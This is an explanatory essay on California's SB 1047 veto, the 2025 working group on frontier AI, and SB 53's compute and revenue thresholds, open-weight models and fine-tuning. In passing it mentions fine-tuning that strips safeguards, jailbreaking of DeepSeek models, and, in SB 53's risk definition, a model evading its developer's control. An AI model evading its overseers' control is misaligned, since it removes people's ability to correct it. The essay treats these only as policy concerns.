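# How California's SB 53 and its 2025 working group treated smaller and open-source AI developers

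## SB 1047, its veto and the dispute over small and open developers

In September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which placed transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The law followed a report by a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, which the California Governor's Office (2025) released on 17 June 2025. The working group and the legislature both had to decide how far rules meant for the largest companies should apply to start-ups, universities and developers who publish their models for anyone to use. The same question had divided California in 2024, when the legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

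### Foundation models, compute and open weights

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output, over an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total number of operations is the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Although training compute is only a proxy for danger, it is convenient for a law that has to sort models before anyone can test them, because developers can estimate it before a model exists.

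A developer can also fine-tune a finished model by training it on more data, which changes its weights and usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the main run.

A closed model stays on servers the developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. An open-source model comes with terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it, and its developer usually releases more than the weights, such as the training code. Participants in the 2024 dispute mostly called both open-weight and open-source models "open source".

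A developer that has published its model's weights cannot take them back, because removing the download does not affect existing copies. Other people can run those copies on their own machines without connecting to the developer, so the developer has no record of their use and cannot stop it. Users can also fine-tune a copy until its safeguards no longer hold. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argued in relation to SB 1047 that those who release open code cannot realistically track what others change in it or guarantee that an "off switch" works.

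In its 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that outsiders can examine open AI tools but can also alter them for harmful ends, while closed tools are harder to misuse but independent experts cannot examine them.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its duties applied to developers of "covered models". Under the final text in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), a newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. An Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that compute, so the bill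 was aimed at models that did not yet exist.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and build the capability for a "full shutdown". Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

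The bill's key term for open developers was "derivative". The release ban applied if a covered model or its derivative posed an unreasonable risk, and derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and certain fine-tuned copies. A person who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone whose fine-tuning fell short of either threshold had no obligations under the bill.

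The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted that its division of responsibility for modified models could work. The June version made the original developer responsible for its model's safety after any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original training compute. The committee compared that limit with leaked figures for OpenAI's GPT-4, which put its training data at about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI had said that its models' behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of that data. A very small amount of fine-tuning could therefore make a safe model unsafe, and the original developer would still have been responsible. The committee's remedy was to let a state body revise the compute limits from 2027 as evidence came in.

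### The objections and Wiener's amendments

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill...*, Li (2024) argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might switch off. Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, thought this "kill switch" would devastate open-source development and hurt universities even more, because students and academics learn and experiment on open-weight models.

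Wiener answered early on that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, but the bill took longer to reflect this. In June the Assembly committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no immutable kill switch, and it excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. However, its draft still listed "a covered model" without that limit. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed this out in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, and it was right about the text at the time. The final version reads "a covered model controlled by a developer", which largely resolved the objection.

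Developers' responsibility for other people's misuse was harder to resolve by redrafting the bill. Li objected that no developer, least of all a beginning coder or entrepreneur, can predict every use of a model. Mozilla (2024) published a joint letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organizations central to open AI development, comparing a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will type a ransom note on it. The three organizations asked for duties in proportion to each party's ability to prevent harm, but also praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In June more than 100 start-ups had signed a Y Combinator letter arguing that liability should rest with those who abuse a model, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*.

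Supporters thought this misdescribed the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Li that it required reasonable safeguards against a short list of extreme harms, not a forecast of every use. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks before a model spreads, without unduly burdening those who build on it. If released weights cannot be recalled, their developer can act only before release, which strengthens the argument for a duty at that point. It also makes the duty heavier for an open developer than for a closed one, which can keep monitoring and correcting its model after release.

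Critics also disputed how many small developers the thresholds would cover. Li called the thresholds arbitrary and warned that academic models, then well below them, would exceed them if governments funded university research as she hoped. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that growth in compute would soon bring many more under the bill. The firm added that the bill would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way.

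The firm was correct that the fine-tuning rule then had no minimum cost, but its other claims were weaker. Merely modifying a model did not make anyone a "developer" under the bill, and money raised from investors is not the same as money spent on the compute for one model. The forecast about growth also did not account for the cost test. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of training a 10^26-operation model can fall below $100 million, which would take the model outside the bill. The Assembly committee raised this as a potential gap in coverage.

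The bill's indirect effects were probably the larger worry for small developers. Most of them would never train a covered model, but many built on models that big companies gave away. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto had 228 signatories, including professors at Berkeley and Stanford and many start-up founders. In it, a research scientist at NVIDIA predicted that the bill would make it far too risky for large organizations to publish their weights. The signatories of a coalition letter on the website of the R Street Institute, a think tank, likewise expected open models near the frontier to gradually disappear. Because of the veto, nobody could test these predictions about how companies like Meta would respond to legal risk.

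Wiener insisted throughout that small developers were not his target. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said at a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He also announced the $100 million test there, which the first version of the bill had lacked, and said he had turned down advocates who wanted a licensing system for large models. A larger set of amendments followed on 15 August. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

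| Provision | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | Covered models, and derivatives under its control | Covered models and derivatives under its control |
| Standard for preventing critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
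| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement without a perjury penalty |
| Body that updates the compute thresholds | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency |

Calvin presented the $10 million figure as a permanent protection for open-source developers, because no agency could lower it. Each person's spending counted separately, so a start-up's total did not include what others had already spent on fine-tuning. The final bill also used the figure in its definition of a fine-tuned derivative. On a literal reading, a fine-tune costing less than that might not have been a derivative, which would have left the original developer's responsibility for it uncertain.

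The amendments did not satisfy the open-source groups. The bill still barred the release of a covered model if its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, which was the central difficulty for open-weight developers. Lemley thought compliance would remain a significant burden despite the changes. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9. Even after the final votes, Mozilla asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source.

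### The veto and the request for a report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, while applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

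Newsom objected that the bill left out small models, whereas start-ups and open-source developers had feared that it would cover them. Taken literally, his reasoning could support rules for a small company with a dangerous specialized model, which the start-ups had not asked for. In his veto message, he gave no example of such a model and did not mention open-source or open-weight models. Like the bill's opponents, he did warn against curtailing innovation.

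Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He insisted that any framework rest on evidence, including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where their capabilities are heading. Wiener replied that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, Legal Dive reported.

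On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three people to help supply that analysis. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) named Li, who had published her criticism of SB 1047 less than eight weeks earlier; Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society; and Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They were to help California develop "workable guardrails" based on a scientific study of frontier models and their capabilities and risks. In December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025, a public comment period, and a final report to the governor and legislature by that summer (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024).

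## What the 2025 working group advised on thresholds and open models

The working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), three months later. The report took no position on any particular bill. It mainly recommended ways to produce better evidence about AI: published information on safety practices, independent evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. A separate chapter, "Scoping", covered which companies should have these duties.

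The chapter starts from the principle that a company's duties should be proportionate to the risk its activity creates, and that the company should have the resources to comply. Governments usually pursue this with thresholds, which compare a quantity with a fixed value, such as a model's training compute with 10^26 FLOP. A threshold can spare small firms, as when the US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from recordkeeping duties. It can also direct regulators to the firms that matter most, as the Dodd-Frank Act does by singling out banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The working group accepted that every threshold is imperfect, because most risks rise continuously and the quantities regulators can measure only approximate them.

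### Four kinds of threshold and three practical tests

Bommasani and colleagues distinguished four kinds of threshold and matched each with an existing rule from another field.

| Kind of threshold | Possible use in AI policy | Existing rule in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lighter duties for companies with few employees | Federal workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
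| Cost | Scrutiny of models that take a lot of compute to develop | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year in some categories, or 250 tons in others |
| Model | Scrutiny of models that score highly at finding software vulnerabilities | A federal product-safety law limits lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million |
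| Impact | Scrutiny of models with many commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

The group classed training compute as a cost, along with money, data and energy. It said a model's impact depends on how it is used as well as how many people use it, since some models help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care.

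Whether a threshold works in practice depends partly on when anyone can know the quantity it uses. A developer can estimate training compute before training, but it gets evaluation results only once the model exists and sees downstream impact only after release. If a developer learns only after release that a law covers it, the law cannot sensibly require it to have taken special care with training data.

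The quantity must also be measurable by a method that people broadly agree on, or implementation may stall while they argue about it. Outsiders should be able to verify the result. The group cited an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them. Outsiders can sometimes rerun a risk evaluation, but to check training compute they may need to monitor the developer's computing resources, and they may have no way to observe the size of its training dataset.

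The group did not apply these tests to revenue or head count, but both would meet them fairly well. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run, accountants have standard ways to measure it, and auditors or tax authorities can check it. The argument against developer-level thresholds therefore has to be based on how poorly a company's size tracks the risk of its models.

### The default rule and the three conclusions

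Bommasani and colleagues recommended that thresholds match the policy's purpose by default. If legislators want to encourage start-ups, they may reasonably exempt small businesses by head count or revenue. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability, they should look at how models perform in tests of that capability. If they want to address large-scale disruption, they should use a measure of impact.

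The group doubted that any single metric could serve all these purposes. It pointed to the EU's AI Act, which by default treats a model trained with 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. The regulator can also weigh other evidence, such as benchmark results or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the numerical thresholds miss. The group wanted California to be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value.

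It then drew three conclusions about the AI industry in 2025. The most relevant to small developers was that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable". Small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models, and the group cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as head count. A size threshold could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

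The working group advised against using training compute alone as a threshold. Compute is known early, fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, so legislators may have to update a fixed threshold very often. Models that handle different media also use vastly different amounts of compute, and a compute figure doesn't reflect how widely people use a model.

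Recent technical changes made these problems worse. Developers were spending more compute on inference (running a finished model), because a model that works longer on a question often answers it better. They were also training models on text produced by other models, which makes compute harder to count. The group concluded that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an "initial filter", an easy way to find developers that may deserve a closer look.

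The working group used the phrase "most attractive option" to compare compute only with other measures of cost, such as dataset size and money spent. Some readers took this as a stronger endorsement. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, summarized the group as noting that compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, and left out the group's advice against using compute alone.

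The group found risk evaluations and observed impact more promising because they come closest to what a safety policy is meant to control, but both are hard to apply. It was unclear which evaluations were reliable enough to have legal consequences, although the group thought that testing by the US and British government AI institutes, and the companies' own safety frameworks, might provide a basis for agreement. Observed impact is especially hard to apply to open models because their developers may not know who uses them.

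### Whether the advice on small developers is consistent

The group approved of exempting start-ups by head count or revenue, but it also called developer-level thresholds generally undesirable. The two statements are compatible because they concern different uses of company size. The group was criticizing "generic" thresholds, which would rely on size to identify the developers whose models matter, though it is a poor indicator of that. An exemption for start-ups is meant to limit the burden of compliance, and a company's size is a reasonable guide to how much of that burden it can bear.

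The tension returns when one law has both purposes. A safety rule should cover a small company with a highly capable model, but a start-up exemption should spare it. The default rule can't help legislators choose between these aims, because it applies only once they have decided what the policy is for. The group neither proposed a start-up exemption for a law on frontier models nor ruled one out.

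Combining thresholds solves part of the problem. If a law applies only to companies above both a compute threshold and a size threshold, it excludes a large retailer experimenting with AI, because the retailer has not trained a model above the compute threshold. But it also excludes a small company with a powerful model, as in the DeepSeek example. Legislators can reduce that gap by using compute to decide which developers the law covers and size to decide how much it requires of each one, as SB 53 later did with revenue.

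The group also gave no staff or revenue figures for DeepSeek, so readers cannot tell which size thresholds the company would have escaped. The group's remark about Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI mentions only head count, and a company with few employees can still have very large sales. Both examples count more against a head-count test than against a revenue test.

About three weeks after the final report, the Carnegie Endowment, which Cuéllar leads, published a paper arguing for the opposite approach. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that characteristics of the company should trigger regulation, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or compute. They accepted the use of proxies, but thought training compute was becoming a worse one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding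 and mathematics, yet was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also showed that training compute is hard to define for legal purposes. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute used to repeat work after a training run failed. States could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not another, and developers could choose how they count compute to stay just below the threshold.

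Much of the working group's criticism does not apply to their proposal, because spending on AI is not a generic measure of size. A spending threshold would include a laboratory with few employees and a large computing budget, and leave out a big company that was only trying out AI. The objection about cheap development still applies, because a company that reached the frontier on a small budget could stay below the threshold. The working group had noted that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling, and cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence.

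### Comments on the draft

The working group received more than 60 submissions on its March draft. Academia, business and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of them. Bommasani and colleagues summarized the comments without attributing them, but several organizations published their own.

Commenters widely agreed that thresholds must change over time, but they disagreed about basing them on compute. Some called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the working group to reject them more firmly as a weak proxy for risk. Everyone who addressed compute thresholds acknowledged that they have significant flaws.

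Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, defended compute thresholds in the most detail. In comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), speaking for themselves and not the institute, preferred compute, combined with other metrics, to developer-level thresholds. They reasoned that the special challenges of foundation models come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. This is their main disagreement with Ball and Ramakrishnan.

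They also thought training compute still mattered despite the growth of inference. When two models get the same compute to work on a question, the one trained with more compute usually does better. They still considered capability tests a closer guide to risk, and suggested using compute to select models for capability testing. They asked the group to add four criteria to its three practical tests: how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly companies can tell whether it covers them, and how well it adapts over time.

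For small developers, the working group's most useful suggestion was to stop relying on a single threshold to set every obligation. The group wrote that arguments about scope often stall over whether a threshold burdens a particular group too heavily, when legislators could address that group directly. Legislators could exempt small businesses, or require them to report without requiring the same evaluations as larger companies. They could also release a model from some duties if months of use had shown that it did not contribute materially to a particular risk.

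Arnold and Bernardo pressed hardest for a way to update the thresholds, warning that legislators tend to leave one out. They said the final SB 1047 allowed only an adjustment for inflation, which was not quite right, since the bill let a state agency revise its compute thresholds. Their practical advice was still sound. They recommended regular reviews, an agency with enough expertise, and a clause stating the law's purpose, to keep officials from applying a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots.

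Other groups were less specific about thresholds. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil-liberties organization, welcomed using cost and other metrics alongside compute. The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, asked for oversight scaled to risk but did not propose a threshold.

In the final report, the working group criticized relying on compute alone more strongly and made a stronger call for updating thresholds. It added references to algorithmic efficiency, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and the problem of modified models. It kept its list of three practical tests and did not add Arnold and Bernardo's four.

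### Open and modified models

The working group named two open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, among the most capable models of March 2025, so it did not treat openness as an issue only for smaller developers. It discussed openness mainly in its chapter on transparency, where Bommasani and colleagues associated open models with benefits to innovation, competition, privacy and science, and noted that malicious actors may find them easier to misuse.

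The working group also distinguished openness from transparency. Anyone can inspect published weights, which helps research on safety and security, but a developer can release weights while disclosing little about how it made them. Among the 14 major developers rated in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, however, those with open weights scored higher on average, especially on disclosing how they built their models. The group noted that the EU exempts open models from the AI Act's transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk, but it did not recommend that California do the same.

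The group's most practical suggestion for open models was that the companies hosting them could publish periodic reports on downloads, queries or users. This would give policymakers some evidence of the models' impact without requiring developers to collect it. Policymakers still could not tell from download counts what people did with their copies.

The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* objected that the draft discussed open source only in the context of transparency. The Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, wanted the group to recommend open development as a way to address wider governance concerns. It also opposed making model developers police downstream uses, because risk depends on the setting, and summarizing a restaurant menu is very different from summarizing a patient's symptoms. The final report has a stronger discussion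 of openness but still places it under transparency.

Arnold and Bernardo proposed a more concrete rule. They considered existing open-source systems clearly beneficial on balance and suggested a general exemption that legislators could narrow later. Before restricting open systems, the state would have to show that they materially increased a specific risk beyond what already existed, that milder measures were inadequate, and that the restriction was narrowly tailored. The working group also advised policymakers to focus on this added, or "marginal", risk, but it applied the idea to foundation models in general and did not make it a test for open ones.

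Bommasani and colleagues addressed modified models, which had caused much trouble for SB 1047, in a footnote. They wrote that policymakers may want to give the original developer different duties from a company that later modifies the model, and that attention to such derivatives is essential for proportionate regulation. They did not suggest where one company's responsibility should end and the other's begin. Arnold and Bernardo went a little further, writing that duplicate paperwork for similar models could be merged, but that rules against specific dangers may need to cover modified and distilled versions to remain effective.

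The group listed the governance of open and closed models as a subject outside its scope that should be studied later. Many commenters had raised the issue, some stressing the benefits of open release and others the dangers. Many of them recommended a federal study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration as a starting point.

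## Whom SB 53 covers and what it asks of each group

Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies a compute test first and a revenue test second. A company that has never trained a model above the compute threshold has no duties under the law, regardless of its revenue.

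### The two tests and the duties attached to them

The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or has started to train one. The law therefore covers a company as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold.

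A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are parent companies, subsidiaries and companies under the same control. A small AI laboratory owned by a retail chain must add the chain's revenue to its own, but not the revenue of an investor that doesn't control it. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 therefore becomes large in 2027.

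Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

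| Duty | Developer below the compute line | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at each release | None | Website, contact mechanism, release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
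| Reports of critical safety incidents | None | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
| Ban on materially false or misleading statements | None | Covers catastrophic risk and its management | Also covers compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Whistleblower rules | None in SB 53 | No gagging of or retaliation against safety staff; notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal reporting channel |
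| Frontier AI framework | None | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | None | None | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty | None | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

The enacted version of SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, but some summaries give a higher figure. The explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency* mentions fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September.

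SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. Safety employees, however, can sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them, seek an injunction, and recover attorney's fees if they win. The whistleblower rules also cover more models than the rest of the law. They protect reports about catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold.

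### How the scope changed during 2025

Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. On 9 July, Wiener announced a much broader bill that drew on the working group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The legislature then changed the bill's scope twice in two months, as the July (*SB 53*, 2025) and September analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show.

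| | Text of 8 July | Committee amendments of July | Final text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed for the full duties | No minimum | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Developers above the compute line but below the revenue line | Not applicable | No duties | Basic duties |
| Models subject to transparency reports | All the developer's foundation models | All the developer's foundation models | Frontier models only |
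| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who can redefine coverage | Attorney General, from 2027 | Attorney General, from 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue would have had every duty under the first version of the bill and none under the second, but the final law gave it a short list of duties. The September changes helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million the most, by moving them from the full duties to the basic ones.

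Under the July text, a company that had trained a frontier model would have needed a transparency report for every new foundation model it released, including small open-weight ones. The final law requires a report only for frontier models, so such a company can release open-weight models below the compute threshold without one.

The Attorney General's power to redefine coverage had also protected small developers, because the Attorney General could not use it to add less well-resourced developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, without new legislation. Removing this power therefore mainly took away a quick way to adjust the rules for well-funded companies.

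### How the law compares with the working group's advice

In July, the Assembly committee justified adding a revenue test by citing the working group's advice not to rely on compute alone. But a developer's revenue adds no information about how risky its model is. SB 53 doesn't use capability tests or the number of users to decide who is covered.

The revenue test also goes against the working group's caution about generic developer-level thresholds, though it affects only how much a frontier developer must do. A smaller frontier developer's transparency report does not have to address catastrophic risk, so the public may learn little from it about a dangerous model.

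The legislature adopted the group's criteria for updating thresholds but gave no one else the power to change the thresholds. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether developers can know their status before training, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria closely match the group's three practical tests. The department must also consult the open-source community and take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards.

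The committee expected that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities as well as new numbers, the flexibility the group wanted. The review is less suited to extending the heaviest duties to small companies, because the department must, under the statute, aim the "large" category at well-resourced developers. The legislature left that possibility open in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need additional legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions facing California.

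For now, outsiders can do little to check whether a developer has judged its own status correctly. The transparency report does not have to state how much compute the developer used, and a company that wrongly concludes it is below the compute threshold will not publish a report at all. The working group had warned about rules whose coverage depends on companies' own judgment.

SB 53 follows the rest of the working group's advice only in part. It requires developers to report incidents and lets the public report them voluntarily, as the group recommended. It also excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which reflects the group's emphasis on marginal risk. But the legislature removed the planned audits, despite the group's support for independent evaluation, and did not adopt the group's suggestion that companies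 hosting open models report on downloads or use.

### Open weights and fine-tuning

SB 53 has no open-source exemption. The law defines "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights meets this definition, so an open-weight developer must publish its transparency report by the time the weights go online. Sharing a model with someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can still test a model privately before an open release.

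The law is nevertheless much easier for open developers to follow than SB 1047 would have been. It doesn't ban the release of risky models or require a shutdown capability. In July, the committee proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut down models they still controlled, with an exemption for open-weight models. The final law dropped that requirement. Large developers must describe how they secure model weights only if the weights are "unreleased".

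Incident reporting works less well for open models. The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer whose model runs on other people's machines may never learn of one. Developers of open models therefore have a lighter duty in practice, and the state gets less complete information.

The compute counted toward the threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model. The text does not settle the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, such as whether to include compute used in failed runs.

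### Five cases

A university laboratory that trains only models below 10^26 operations has no obligations under SB 53, but the law has no academic exemption for larger models. Many research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If those receipts count as gross revenue, which the statute does not define, a university that trained such a model could be a large frontier developer even if its laboratory had a modest budget.

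A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the start of the run, but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish the seven basic items in the table, which it can do in a model card, as many developers already publish one with each model. It must also report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. This is a small burden next to the cost of training. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), Wiener's office put spending on the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so such a start-up would need substantial outside investment. If a company with revenue above $500 million took control of the start-up, it would become a large frontier developer.

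A large company that releases the weights of a frontier model is subject to all of SB 53's duties. Before release, it must follow its published framework, including any procedures it sets out for assessing risks and deciding whether to deploy. When it releases the model, it must publish summaries of those assessments. If the same company releases a smaller open-weight model below the compute threshold, it does not have to publish a transparency report for that model.

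The hardest firm to classify is one that downloads another developer's open frontier model and fine-tunes it. Suppose the original developer used 2 × 10^26 operations and the firm adds 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. On one reading, the firm is a frontier developer, because the definition of a frontier model counts the compute from both the original run and later modifications, which puts the modified model above the threshold. On another, the law doesn't cover the firm, because a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, and the firm itself has used only 10^24 operations.

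The second reading is more convincing because it gives meaning to the words about what the person has used and fits the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Under the first, anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model, even on a single machine, would be a frontier developer. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the definition of a frontier model for how to count compute, so the text still permits the first reading. SB 1047 avoided this uncertainty by setting a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning.

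The original developer's duties are also partly unclear. It does not have to publish a transparency report for the firm's version, because that duty falls on the developer that deploys a model. It must, however, report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the law does not specify whether a copy that someone else has modified is still "its" model. Trade associations asked for a clarification, but the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows no amendments after 5 September.

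DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model that the Chinese company released in December 2024, falls well below the line. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for any one token, about 37 billion, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

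6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10^26. Later training would have to add about 29 times the original compute to bring the model under SB 53. The working group cited DeepSeek as a warning against thresholds based on company size, but the law's compute test already excludes this model, so lowering or removing the revenue threshold would not bring it in.

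The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that SB 53 still did not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and the Carnegie Endowment expected other major labs to cross it soon.

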